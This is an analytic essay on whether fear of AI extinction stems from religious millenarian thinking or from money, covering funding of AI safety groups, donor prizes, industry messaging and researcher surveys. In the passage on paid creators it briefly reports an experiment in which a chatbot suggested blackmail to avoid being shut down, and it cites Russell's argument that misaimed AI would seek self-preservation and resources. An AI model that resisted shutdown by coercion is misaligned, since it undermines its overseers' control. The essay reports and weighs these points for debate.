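In "Millennial Tendencies in Responses to Apocalyptic Threats", a chapter in the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited, the sociologist James Hughes described millennialism as an impulse found in China and India as well as in Christian Europe. He also saw it in secular predictions about technology, including the idea of a coming Singularity, a point at which machine intelligence rapidly surpasses our own. He warned his readers, people who study catastrophes, that the impulse can distort judgement, making some people fatalistic and others too sure of rescue. If Hughes is right that the impulse is so widespread, a writer on AI could share it without inheriting anything from Revelation. That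 weakens the case that fear of AI extinction descends from Christian prophecy, but a critic could still attribute the fear to a common human readiness to believe that everything is about to change.

The timing doesn't support a descent from Christian prophecy either. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor asks when large numbers of people first expected technology to destroy civilisation. He finds no such fear in the early Industrial Revolution. In the 1860s some intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industry would collapse, but the public took little notice. Popular fear arrived abruptly after the First World War, when millions had seen what machine guns and industrial supply lines could do. If Christian expectations had been the main cause, the fear should have appeared earlier, when technology was already changing daily life and churches had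 at least as much influence. Landau-Taylor's survey is a magazine essay and not exhaustive, but it suggests that experience of new weapons mattered more than scripture.

Evidence about the believers themselves would help most. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum said, without giving figures, that many people come to the movement from strict religious backgrounds, including evangelical, Mormon and Orthodox Jewish ones, and suggested that a story that ends in either salvation or destruction relieves their uncertainty. If people raised this way were much more worried about AI than otherwise similar people, that would be real evidence that the fear descends from religious prophecy. A member of the community in *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor* told Metz, a journalist, that he had relied too heavily on the analogy with religion and that it didn't adequately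 explain how these people think. Both insiders and outsiders can misread the believers' motives, and neither group has compared levels of worry across religious backgrounds.

### Evangelicals, climate scientists and Toby Ord

In 2022, *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, by an undergraduate in philosophy and religious studies, used the resemblance to criticise how Ord ranked risks. In *The Precipice*, Ord had estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about 10 per cent from AI and 0.1 per cent from climate change. The paper argued that this ranking played down the climate crisis, much as belief in the end times does among some evangelicals. In a 2014 Pew Research Center poll, 28 per cent of white evangelicals said that human activity was responsible for climate change, compared with 50 per cent of Americans as a whole.

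The student argues that because everyone who has predicted the end of the world by some past date has been wrong, anyone who makes a new prediction should show how it differs from the old ones and why the difference makes it believable. Climate scientists can do this. Their forecasts extend processes that people can already observe, and a review of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000 found that all had correctly projected warming and 10 had also matched the rate. The evangelicals rely on scripture, which has no such record of correct predictions.

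The student thinks AI researchers fail the test too, because their field has so often promised too much. In 1973 James Lighthill reported to the British authorities that most people working on AI were disappointed with the results of the previous 25 years. Japan's Fifth Generation Project, which began in 1981 and cost the government about $850 million, ended "with a whimper" in 1992. The student also objects that believers in an AI apocalypse expect a sudden break in history, as evangelicals do, while climate scientists describe a gradual process.

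The comparison of track records is the strongest part of the essay. If AI researchers forecast badly, readers should discount their forecasts whether or not those forecasts resemble religious prophecy. But the failed forecasts that the student lists were too optimistic about how fast AI would advance. They would justify much more doubt about the date of superintelligence than about what it would do.

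One commenter pointed out that recent forecasts of when AI would advance had often been too cautious, citing a Google program's defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and the language model GPT-3. The student accepted that these cases made the risk somewhat more credible, but still wouldn't rank it above climate change before general AI existed. ChatGPT came out a few months later, and it has since become much harder to argue that AI never lives up to its promises.

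A commenter who had worked on climate for almost ten years objected that environmentalism also has an apocalyptic streak, and that scholars such as Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky had written about its likeness to the beliefs of religious sects. The commenter added that the essay had not compared like with like, since many of climate scientists' intermediate predictions had come true, but so had many predictions about the speed of AI progress, and the final catastrophe had arrived in neither case. The student replied that larger storms and melting glaciers already look apocalyptic, and that climate change has no equivalent of the virtual heavens and godlike beings in AI stories.

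Another commenter pointed out that most climate scientists don't predict human extinction. The student replied that "apocalyptic" in the essay covered any global catastrophe, including one that left survivors. This reply seriously weakens the comparison with Ord, because his 0.1 per cent estimate covered only existential catastrophe. He could accept everything that climate scientists have published and still keep his ranking.

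A commenter also asked whether the discoverer of the greenhouse effect was more of a prophet than a scientist, since the effect was first proposed in 1824, long before anyone measured the warming. The student said that climate change had never looked like a religious apocalypse, because people already knew about other ecological damage when they began to worry about it. That explains why the public took the warning calmly, but it doesn't address the commenter's point that a good theory can justify a forecast before the event.

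The student was 95 per cent confident that predictions of AI doom parallel religious narratives, but was unsure how much this should lower their credibility, and admitted to a personal distrust of anything that looks like religion. The student rejected Ord's ranking and his picture of a sudden takeover, but still saw a danger in AI. Companies are handing more and more decisions to many separate systems that maximise profit, and these could damage human life without any single machine seizing power.

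### When the flood didn't come

The sceptic on the Forum who found AI safety "quasi religious" wanted somebody to study effective altruists as the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter had studied the Seekers in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956). Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, announced that beings from space had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists and their assistants joined the group under false pretences to observe it. They reported that when no flood came, the most committed members believed more firmly and, for the first time, tried to win converts. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when what they believe conflicts with what they have seen or done.

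The study now looks like unreliable evidence that each missed date would make believers in AI safety surer of themselves. In 2025 Thomas Kelly published "Debunking 'When Prophecy Fails'", based on newly available archival papers. He found that the group had been seeking converts well before the predicted date. He also found that, contrary to the book's account, Martin recanted afterwards and the members soon gave up the belief and drifted apart. According to Kelly, the researchers had interfered heavily with the events they claimed to observe. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority, and the team fabricated psychic messages.

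Kelly's work removes the best-known example of a group clinging to a failed prophecy, but other groups may still have done so, and it doesn't show that people give up their beliefs easily. Even if the example had held up, it would have been hard to apply in 2022, because the dates that worried people in AI safety were still in the future. The closest case is Yudkowsky's expectation, when he was young, that a different technology would kill everyone within a decade. He later came to fear AI instead, and critics and defenders could disagree about whether he was clinging to a belief in doom or had learned from his mistake.

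### Worldviews, conspiracy theories and fashions

By 2025 the critics had begun to rely less on biblical comparisons. A Vox writer who had studied philosophy found *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* alarmingly persuasive, then found the opposing case, that AI is a normal technology like electricity, persuasive too. Moving between them was like seeing the same drawing first as a duck and then as a rabbit. The writer concluded that each must be a worldview, in which assumptions, ways of reading evidence, predictions and values support one another so closely that a faulty part is hard to see.

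This is a good description of what it is like to read the debate. But it doesn't favor either side, because the author says that people who think AI is normal have a worldview too. The headline, which says the doomers aren't making an argument, is much harsher than the article. The author recommends taking each story apart and examining the pieces, which means going back to the arguments.

Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, an article for MIT Technology Review, criticized an assumption that optimists and pessimists share. Heaven called the idea of a smarter-than-human machine that can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality", and said that once readers see this, other parallels with conspiracy thinking become obvious. HOLO's *AGI Hype Mirrors Conspiracy Thinking, Experts Argue* (2025) highlighted a remark to Heaven by the anthropologist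 of religion Jeremy Cohen, who linked magical thinking about AGI to the religious imagery in today's conspiracy theories. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, in a passage reposted as *Are you feeling it?*, said that AGI differs from computers and the internet because it doesn't exist.

"Conspiracy theory" is a poor label for this, because conspiracy theorists usually claim that powerful people are plotting in secret, while AI companies say publicly that they are trying to build AGI. The fact that nobody has built it yet doesn't prove much either, since physicists warned about atomic bombs before any existed. Heaven's more important claim is that the idea has no basis in reality. That depends on what AI systems can do, and they could do much more a year after he wrote.

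Landau-Taylor offers the most developed of these later accounts, and he doesn't think millenarianism explains the fear. In his article for Palladium, he grants that millenarianism and fear of AI have similar psychological effects on believers, but notes that millenarians expect Christ to bring a permanent utopia, while those who fear AI expect technology to bring destruction. He prefers to compare AI with a series of modern scares. In each, intellectuals describe something that would end civilisation if it went far enough. Some of them then describe vividly how it could happen within a decade or two, usually with careful qualifications that activists, journalists and novelists leave out. After twenty or thirty years, most people get tired of waiting, without anyone announcing that the danger has passed. If fear of AI follows this pattern, counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the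 public will lose interest some time between 2042 and 2052.

Landau-Taylor's earliest example is the fear, widespread after the First World War, that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. Most people who voiced it did not blame a particular weapon, but Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament in 1932 that the next war would wipe out European civilisation and that air power would do most of the damage. The Second World War killed roughly 7 per cent of Europe's population, which Landau-Taylor estimates was about the same share as the seventeenth-century Thirty Years' War. His later examples are fears of worldwide radiation, mass starvation, exhausted resources, nuclear winter and an uninhabitably hot planet.

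A record like this should make people slower to believe the next warning. But Landau-Taylor makes it look worse than it was by counting dangers that people removed along with dangers that never existed. He says himself that most wealthy countries made industry clean up its waste in the 1970s and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The warnings presumably helped bring about those changes. Johnson's article on AI doomsaying mentions the prophet Jonah, who is a better comparison here than Revelation. Jonah told the people of Nineveh that God would destroy their city, they repented, and God spared it. Landau-Taylor is also too quick to dismiss nuclear winter, since scientists still argue about it and no large nuclear war has tested it.

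He doesn't claim that the pattern settles the question. He writes that technology has become steadily more destructive since 1918 and that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits. He objects to the jump from saying that a catastrophe is possible to saying that it will happen soon, and he thinks the people warning about AI have covered that gap with impressive-looking graphs and surveys. He also thinks stories of technological doom attract a huge audience whether or not their reasoning is good, so the people who tell them have something to gain.

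## Did AI safety organisations have a financial reason to overstate the danger?

Yes, they had the same incentive as any charity. Donors usually give more to work on a danger if they think it is large and close. People who accept this still disagree about whether the incentive changed what anyone in AI safety believed or told the public, and whether people with an interest in understating the danger were any less biased.

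### How money can bias honest people

Money can distort a field even if everyone in it is honest. Suppose 100 students take an introductory course on AI safety and honestly estimate the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Sixty say 1 per cent, thirty say 10 per cent and ten say 50 per cent, so the average is 8.6 per cent. The ten most worried students and ten of those who said 10 per cent take jobs in AI safety, and the rest find other work. The average estimate among the twenty who entered the field is 30 per cent, although no one has changed their mind.

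Donors strengthen the effect, because people who think extinction likely are the most willing to pay for work on it and will tend to fund applicants who agree with them. An employee who starts to doubt the danger may leave for another career, or stay and keep quiet in front of colleagues who depend on the same grant. Fundraisers also learn which appeals work. If letters predicting extinction within five years raise more money than letters predicting it within fifty, the charities that predict the earlier date will grow faster, even if all their staff sincerely believe it.

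Most fields mainly attract people who already think the subject is important. This is true of malaria research, and it doesn't make malaria harmless. But malaria deaths can be counted, while AI safety has often had to rely on experts' personal estimates in place of data, so it matters more how those people became experts.

The best message for raising money, though, is that the danger is serious, time is short and the right grant could help. A foundation that thought extinction was certain would have no reason to pay for research. Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" said humanity had almost no chance of survival, which made it a very poor way to raise money.

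When large sums reached AI safety, they came with a milder forecast than the one the field had started with. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe how influence began to pass in 2015 and 2016 from MIRI and its allies to people from effective altruism, who expected AI to improve more gradually than MIRI did and thought the technical problems were less hopeless. One of them was Karnofsky, who built up Open Philanthropy's AI programme from 2016 and made it the field's main source of grants. The newcomers' forecast was still alarming by most people's standards, and the money drew in many researchers who would otherwise have worked on something else.

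### "The AI Timelines Scam"

In 2019, Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, made a related charge in a post called "The AI Timelines Scam". She argued that people in and around AI were under pressure to give early dates for the arrival of AGI, and that many listeners had fallen for these forecasts.

One of her examples was an organisation that expected AGI within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, saying that publishing them would help somebody build AGI sooner. A reader guessed that she meant MIRI. Outsiders can't check a forecast like that, and it makes the forecaster's work look urgent.

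She also studied how AI researchers had replied on Twitter to Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. Many complained about how he made his point that deep learning struggled with reasoning, but didn't dispute the point itself. Taylor thought these complaints left the public with too rosy a picture of the technology. A researcher she had quoted wrote to say that she had taken him slightly out of context, and that he was considerably more sceptical about early AGI than Marcus was. She added a note to the post.

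Scott Alexander objected first to the word "scam", which he thought should not cover people who honestly report conclusions they reached through unconscious bias. He later wrote an essay on this, "Against Lie Inflation". He agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic about when AGI would arrive. But he said that most of the people he knew who expected AGI soon worked for nonprofits, and that a belief isn't false just because someone holds it for a foolish reason.

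Alexander's main objection was that Taylor had counted the biases on only one side. Suppose someone called the Democratic Party a scam because many Americans support it out of family habit or because they saw its advertisements. Republicans have similar biases, so listing the Democrats' biases doesn't show which party has misled more people. Alexander thought Taylor could have written an equally compelling essay about biases towards late dates. If so, her essay was no evidence that forecasts were too early on balance. He suggested surveying AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying.

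Taylor answered that she couldn't have written the opposite essay without lying. She said courts hear cases even when someone could argue the other side, because some cases turn out stronger than others. She couldn't prove that there was no equally strong case for a bias towards late dates, she said, because that would mean proving a negative. She also argued that a newly discovered pressure in one direction was still real even if other pressures opposed it.

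Another commenter then outlined part of the essay that Taylor said she couldn't write. According to this commenter, AI researchers mostly favoured late dates and associated early ones with hype. The field had lost its funding before when its promises failed, in slumps known as AI winters, and researchers who had lived through them thought it safer and more respectable to be cautious. The fear of losing funding is also a financial motive, but it favours later dates. Someone else answered Alexander's point about nonprofits by saying that universities and think tanks sell advice, so they gain when a new technology seems to bring both great opportunities and great risks.

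Taylor was entitled to write about one side only, but a reader who wants to know whether the forecasts were too early needs both. Her own view of the dates rested on her assessment of the technical arguments for early AGI. She said that if she had found them convincing, she would have written a very different post, or none. Six years later, a commenter under the post admitted having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact, and said the boosters of 2019, "whatever their incentives", had been right that people underrated the technology. That doesn't vindicate every date the boosters gave, but it shows how little anyone could learn from Taylor's list of pressures about where AI was heading.

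The post was also about when AGI would arrive, not how dangerous it would be. Many executives expect AGI soon and look forward to it, while someone who expects it in a century could still fear it.

### The contest entry on conflicts of interest

The pseudonymous 2022 contest entry was about cryptocurrency money and how 80,000 Hours wrote about Bankman-Fried, not about AI forecasts. People who cite it as evidence that money inflated the fear of extinction are using it to support a claim its author never made.

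The author pointed out that 80,000 Hours presented Bankman-Fried as a model of how to earn money to give away. The site discussed his donations at length as a reason to admire him, but never as a reason for caution. The movement hardly discussed cryptocurrency's contentious political aims. The author thought that members had an incentive to protect Bankman-Fried's reputation and might censor themselves without noticing, and added that a scandal involving him would hurt the whole movement. FTX filed for bankruptcy about ten weeks later.

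The author thought the movement should identify and publish its conflicts of interest, and work out how to limit them, whether or not they had any effect. The essay did not try to show that the money had changed anyone's opinion. The author also disclosed a conflict of their own, since the essay was competing for a prize and there was a temptation not to annoy a jury made up mostly of effective altruists.

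Under a repost of the essay, one commenter extended the argument to Moskovitz, saying that a movement that depends on people who got rich from disruptive technology may be slow to criticise the harm such technology does. Another replied that Moskovitz had not been involved in Facebook for many years.

The most careful reply was that every source of funds creates some conflict of interest. Ten very rich donors from ten industries would create ten smaller conflicts. Governments have their own interests, and a charity that relies on thousands of small donations has a strong motive to do what looks good to people who aren't paying close attention. A conflict matters when the donor has a stake in what the charity says. For example, a kidney charity can safely take money from a social media company, but an association of children's doctors should not.

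This test gives an odd result for AI, because Bankman-Fried's fortune came from cryptocurrency, which would have been worth as much whether AI was dangerous or harmless. His grantees had a reason to soften their criticism of cryptocurrency, but they also had a reason to share his priorities, which included AI. They therefore had a real conflict of interest over AI, though it came from his beliefs rather than his business. The reply also doesn't address the author's request, because if all money creates conflicts, that is a good reason to disclose them.

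### How much money was there?

Estimates of AI safety funding in 2022 are rough. Campos and Schiff put Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants at a total of $330 million by 2023, an average of $40 million to $50 million a year since 2016. The Future Fund's roughly $100 million was for all its causes, of which AI was one. Together, the two probably put about $100 million into AI safety in 2022. Smaller sums came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer, and from the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations from effective altruists.

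People who chose their careers in the summer of 2022 had reason to expect much more funding than arrived. *Observations on the Funding Landscape of EA and AI Safety* put the loss from the Future Fund's collapse at several hundred million dollars a year, relative to what the movement had expected.

Figures for individual funders are better for later years. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* has estimates for 2024, and *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* has some for 2025 and 2026, including estimates for two newer grantmakers, Longview and Macroscopic Ventures.

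| Funder | Period | Amount | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 2016 to 2023 | $330 million | AI risk |
| Future Fund | 2022 | about $100 million | all causes |
| Open Philanthropy | 2024 | $63.6 million | AI safety |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2024 | $13.2 million | AI safety |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 2024 | $4 million | AI safety |
| Longview | 2025 | over $60 million | money it directed |
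| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2026 | $20 million to $40 million | planned giving |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 2026 | $100 million | planned giving |

One organisation can now raise what would have been a large share of the field's budget a few years ago. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports the commitments that FAR.AI, a research group, received in 2025. Its funders included Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences. A group with several funders can disagree with one of them more easily than it could have when two donors dominated the field.

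These sums are small compared with the money that goes into building AI. In 2022 Anthropic raised $580 million in one round, more than Open Philanthropy had ever given to AI safety. Bankman-Fried led that round and invested several times as much in Anthropic as he spent on warnings about AI. By 2026 OpenAI was valued at some $850 billion, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held about a quarter of it, a stake worth around $220 billion.

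A talented engineer who cared only about money would therefore have joined an AI company, where, as Campos and Schiff note, salaries were extremely high. That weakens the idea that greed drove the field, but it doesn't answer the sceptic on the Effective Altruism Forum who complained that a fellow student got research funding while knowing little about AI. Someone like that could not easily have got a job at OpenAI, so a grant may have been their best offer.

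Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, offer a worse defence. They say AI safety can't be a significant scheme to collect money, because humanity would be better off for having looked into it even if AI turned out to be easy to make safe and all the researchers lost their jobs. That may be true, but it shows only that the research is worth paying for. The researchers could still be biased, because they would lose their jobs if AI turned out to be easy to make safe.

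### Prizes for changing the Future Fund's mind

On 23 September 2022 the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its mind about AI. Nick Beckstead, who led the fund, wrote that it was really possible that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow", or that the fund should focus on AI even more, or on different aspects of it. He thought others had not examined the fund's assumptions closely enough, and that correcting a mistake could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars.

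The fund published its probabilities and said how far an argument had to shift those probabilities to win a prize. Its announcement defined AGI as AI that would transform the economy about as much as cheap programs able to do any human job would.

| Claim | Fund's probability | Wins $500,000 | Wins $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity goes extinct or loses most of its potential because it loses control of AI | 15% | down to 7% or up to 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
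| AGI arrives by 1 January 2043 | 20% | down to 10% or up to 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2100 | 60% | down to 30% | no prize |

The 15 per cent in the first row applies only if AGI is built by 2070. The fund put the probability of AGI at 20 per cent by 2043 and 60 per cent by 2100, so its figure for 2070 must lie between the two. Multiplying each by 15 per cent gives an overall chance of catastrophe from AGI built by 2070 of between 3 and 9 per cent. So one of the richest donors in the field thought that humanity would very probably avoid such a catastrophe, and was prepared to pay as much for arguments that the risk was lower as for arguments that it was higher.

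The fund also offered $200,000 for a critique good enough to become the standard one, and at least $50,000 to each of the three most informative entries. Beckstead acknowledged that contestants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on a cause would admit they had been wrong. As a check, a panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, would independently review some entries and could recommend prizes that the fund had not awarded.

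Readers objected that the probabilities were Beckstead's own, so contestants had to persuade one man without knowing his doubts. The fund did not promise to read every entry and would rely partly on researchers it trusted to point out the good ones. Most of those researchers presumably shared its worries. One reader noted that about half the winning entries in a recent Open Philanthropy contest had attracted almost no attention online, and that the judges had found them only because they read everything. Others thought three months was too short for an expert with a full-time job, or wanted a judge less worried about AI.

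The most detailed criticism concerned reviews that Open Philanthropy had already requested from outside academics, covering several of the reports that Beckstead relied on. One economist, Dietrich Vollrath, put the probability of explosive economic growth at "Like 0% low", and another, Ben Jones, thought it very unlikely. The critic asked why these reviews had not changed the fund's views, and what a contestant could do that the reviewers had not. Others replied that the critic had exaggerated. Some reviewers had objected to false precision without saying whether the estimates were too high or too low, and Jones had praised the report's balance while disagreeing with its conclusion.

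FTX failed about seven weeks into the contest, and Beckstead, who had resigned, wrote that the fund would probably never pay the prizes. In *Will AI Worldview Prize Funding Be Replaced*, someone who had spent a lot of time on an entry said the $1.5 million had always looked out of reach and suggested a larger number of smaller prizes. Open Philanthropy ran its own version of the contest in 2023 and chose winners.

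The prizes are decent evidence that the fund wanted to be right. A donor's interests differ from those of the charities it supports, because overestimating a danger wastes the donor's money but may bring a charity more funding. But the fund never had to decide whether an unwelcome argument had won, so nobody knows how it would have judged one. The contest also isn't evidence of what the fund's grantees wrote in their applications.

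### Fear as marketing

After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the heads of AI companies began to talk more publicly about extinction. In 2023 several signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics who had accused charities of profiting from the danger now accused the companies of the same thing.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists ways a company might gain from warning that its product could end the world. The warning implies that the product is powerful, which impresses customers and investors, and recruits like to feel that their work is momentous. Frightened legislators may turn to the technology's makers for advice, and strict rules can protect large companies from smaller ones that can't afford to comply. Talk of a future catastrophe also draws attention away from present disputes about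 copyright, surveillance and pay. Bristow and colleagues add that the media gain from a dramatic story, and that well-meaning academics who discuss extinction may unintentionally help the companies. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, says it takes long-term risks seriously, but likewise argues that effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a priority, attract outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley.

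Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the charge in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a supplement to their 2025 book. They say a chief executive's motives have no bearing on how a very intelligent machine would behave. They also say plenty of executives are two-faced. In 2015 Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When he addressed Congress in 2023, he listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and effects on the economy, but not extinction.

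The Altman example is stronger evidence against the marketing theory than the general argument is. If fear of extinction was the way to get favourable regulation, a congressional hearing would have been the place to raise it. But he did sign the statement on extinction later the same month, so his message seems to have depended on the audience, as one would expect of a salesman who found the subject useful with some audiences and embarrassing with others.

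They also say that people with no corporate incentives, themselves included, were giving the warning years before these companies existed. They told Altman and Elon Musk that founding OpenAI was foolish, and advised Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, against his push to build ever larger systems. The fear therefore did not originate with the companies. But MIRI depended on donations, so its staff had the ordinary incentives of a charity, and its circle was never fully separate from the industry. According to Campos and Schiff, Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, then MIRI's lead donor, who became DeepMind's first investor. Open Philanthropy later gave OpenAI $30 million. Critics of the grant within the movement think it sped up a dangerous race, while its defenders say that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere and that the grant bought some influence over safety.

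By 2026 much of the industry treated fear of AI as a threat to its business. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes political funding groups, backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump, that call AI safety campaigners "doomers" and accuse them of holding back American progress. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. If he is right, the warnings discourage at least consumers from wanting AI, which makes them poor advertising to that group.

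The same groups say that safety rules would favour Anthropic, whose founders promised to be more careful than their rivals and whose early investors included Moskovitz and Tallinn. Anthropic says that all AI companies, including itself, need more scrutiny. The charge about favourable regulation now concerns only one company, and it comes from that company's competitors. They would save money if there were no rules, so their accusation deserves as much scepticism as a charity's warning.

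### Paid creators in 2026

For about a decade, donors had paid mainly for work aimed at universities, governments and AI companies. Some now pay people to reach the general public. The article in The Philadelphia Inquirer also describes a closing event in Berkeley for the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for people who make online videos. Fellows had to devote 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society, a topic that included workplace automation as well as catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns about extreme risks from AI, had funded 30 media projects and, according to its application form, planned to spend $100,000 a month.

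Campaigners pay YouTube creators because it can reach far more people than posting videos themselves. ControlAI, a British charity, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own channel in 2025 and early 2026. A video it paid another YouTube creator to make with it got 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of the science programme SciShow got 1.8 million.

Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, gave the clearest example of alarm attracting viewers. Few people watched his video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested that it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. He then found a detail deep in Anthropic's paper that let him replace "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and the video reached 10 million views. The new title wasn't quite a lie, because the word had some basis in the paper. But a creator who sees those figures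 will look for the most frightening detail next time too. Spartz has since moved towards stories about how AI might take over the world because, he said, stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

Payment doesn't seem to have persuaded everyone. Hank Green, SciShow's best-known presenter, leans towards thinking it silly to believe that AI would kill us. On his own channel, he has interviewed both critics of AI hype and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The audience may not be convinced either. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked extinction lowest among its worries about AI, below jobs and human relationships.

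These videos can't explain why anyone feared extinction in 2022. But they make it harder to learn much from the number of people who fear it now, since some will have got the idea from a video that a campaign group paid for.

### When the donors own the AI companies

The biggest new sums come from people who profit from AI. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that Coefficient Giving, a favourite of Anthropic's executives, is on course to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes. According to the technology site TNW, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together hold about $370 billion that they may give to charity. If they gave away a tenth each year, they would give $37 billion, more than 400 times what the three funders in the table gave to AI safety in 2024. Most of that would presumably go to causes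 other than AI safety, and the pledges of Anthropic's founders aren't legally binding.

TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the share prices of the companies being scrutinised. A charity that hopes for a grant from Anthropic's staff has a reason to say that AI is powerful, that its dangers are serious and that Anthropic handles them well. It has much less reason to demand a halt to AI development, because a halt would wipe out its donors' wealth.

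Some people in AI safety already suspect a bias of this kind. One writer looked briefly into several grantmakers and saw financial conflicts of interest at Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Manifund, but none at the Long-Term Future Fund. The writer also said that many safety researchers enjoy machine learning and would lose that work if development stopped, which may be why so few of them want it to stop. A safety researcher at DeepMind accepted that the conflicts were real, but would be shocked if even half of these colleagues were not strongly motivated by reducing the danger. The researcher argued that many had taken up the work because the arguments persuaded them, and that people who only wanted to enjoy machine learning had plenty of other places to go.

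In the Philadelphia Inquirer article, Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and has criticised its safety practices, denies that campaigners raise the alarm to help AI companies. He worries that too many campaigners are "too cozy" with the companies and hesitate to propose anything that would really hurt those businesses. If he is right, the money now gives AI safety organisations a reason to ask for too little.

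## Do people who gain nothing from the alarm share it?

Many people who gain nothing from the alarm share it, although they usually think extinction is much less likely than AI safety workers do. This counts against the view that money explains the belief. If it did, the belief should be rare among people who aren't paid by AI safety donors, it should fade when the money disappears, and people should stop voicing it when doing so harms them.

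### What machine-learning researchers think

Most people who build AI systems don't depend on AI safety grants, and they could lose money or freedom if governments became afraid of their work. They may enjoy thinking that their field is important, but that gives them as much reason to predict great benefits as disasters.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed machine learning researchers four times since 2016. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes the second round, which closed on 3 August 2022, three months before FTX collapsed. The team wrote to about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine learning conferences. It received 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17 per cent.

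Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median respondent gave the worst outcome 5 per cent. Almost half gave it at least 10 per cent, and a quarter gave it zero.

A smaller random group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of their 149 answers was also 5 per cent. Another 162 people estimated the chance that this would happen because humans couldn't control AI, and their median was 10 per cent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second median should be lower. All these answers are rough guesses, and AI Impacts suggests the higher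 figure may be due to chance, since different people answered each question, or to a specific scenario seeming more likely than a vague one.

The latest results, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026 but use answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, the survey team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at any of six leading venues. Ten per cent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment was now 10 per cent, and the mean was 18.3 per cent.

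| Year of answers | Respondents | Median probability of the worst outcome | Year by which machines have a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

The worst outcome in the 2016 row is an "extremely bad" one such as extinction, and in the later rows it is extinction or permanent disempowerment.

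These medians did not rise with AI safety funding. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the figure for 2016, when Open Philanthropy was only starting its AI programme. Funding then grew enormously, but the median stayed at 5 per cent until at least 2023. The average probability given to an extremely bad outcome did rise, from 9 per cent in 2016 to 14 per cent in 2022, so some researchers had become more worried.

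Another answer from 2022 is hard to explain as greed. AI Impacts showed respondents an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a capable machine with slightly wrong goals would try to keep itself running and acquire resources. About 58 per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But only 27 per cent thought working on it was more valuable than working on other AI problems, and 40 per cent thought it was less valuable. Researchers hoping for safety grants would have had reason to call this work more valuable.

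Most of these people are not alarmed in the way that campaigners are, and someone who gives extinction a 10 per cent chance can still spend more time worrying about deepfakes. In the latest survey, 34 per cent wanted AI to develop faster and 34 per cent wanted it to develop more slowly. When asked about the next thirty years, 83 per cent had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, of whom only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern.

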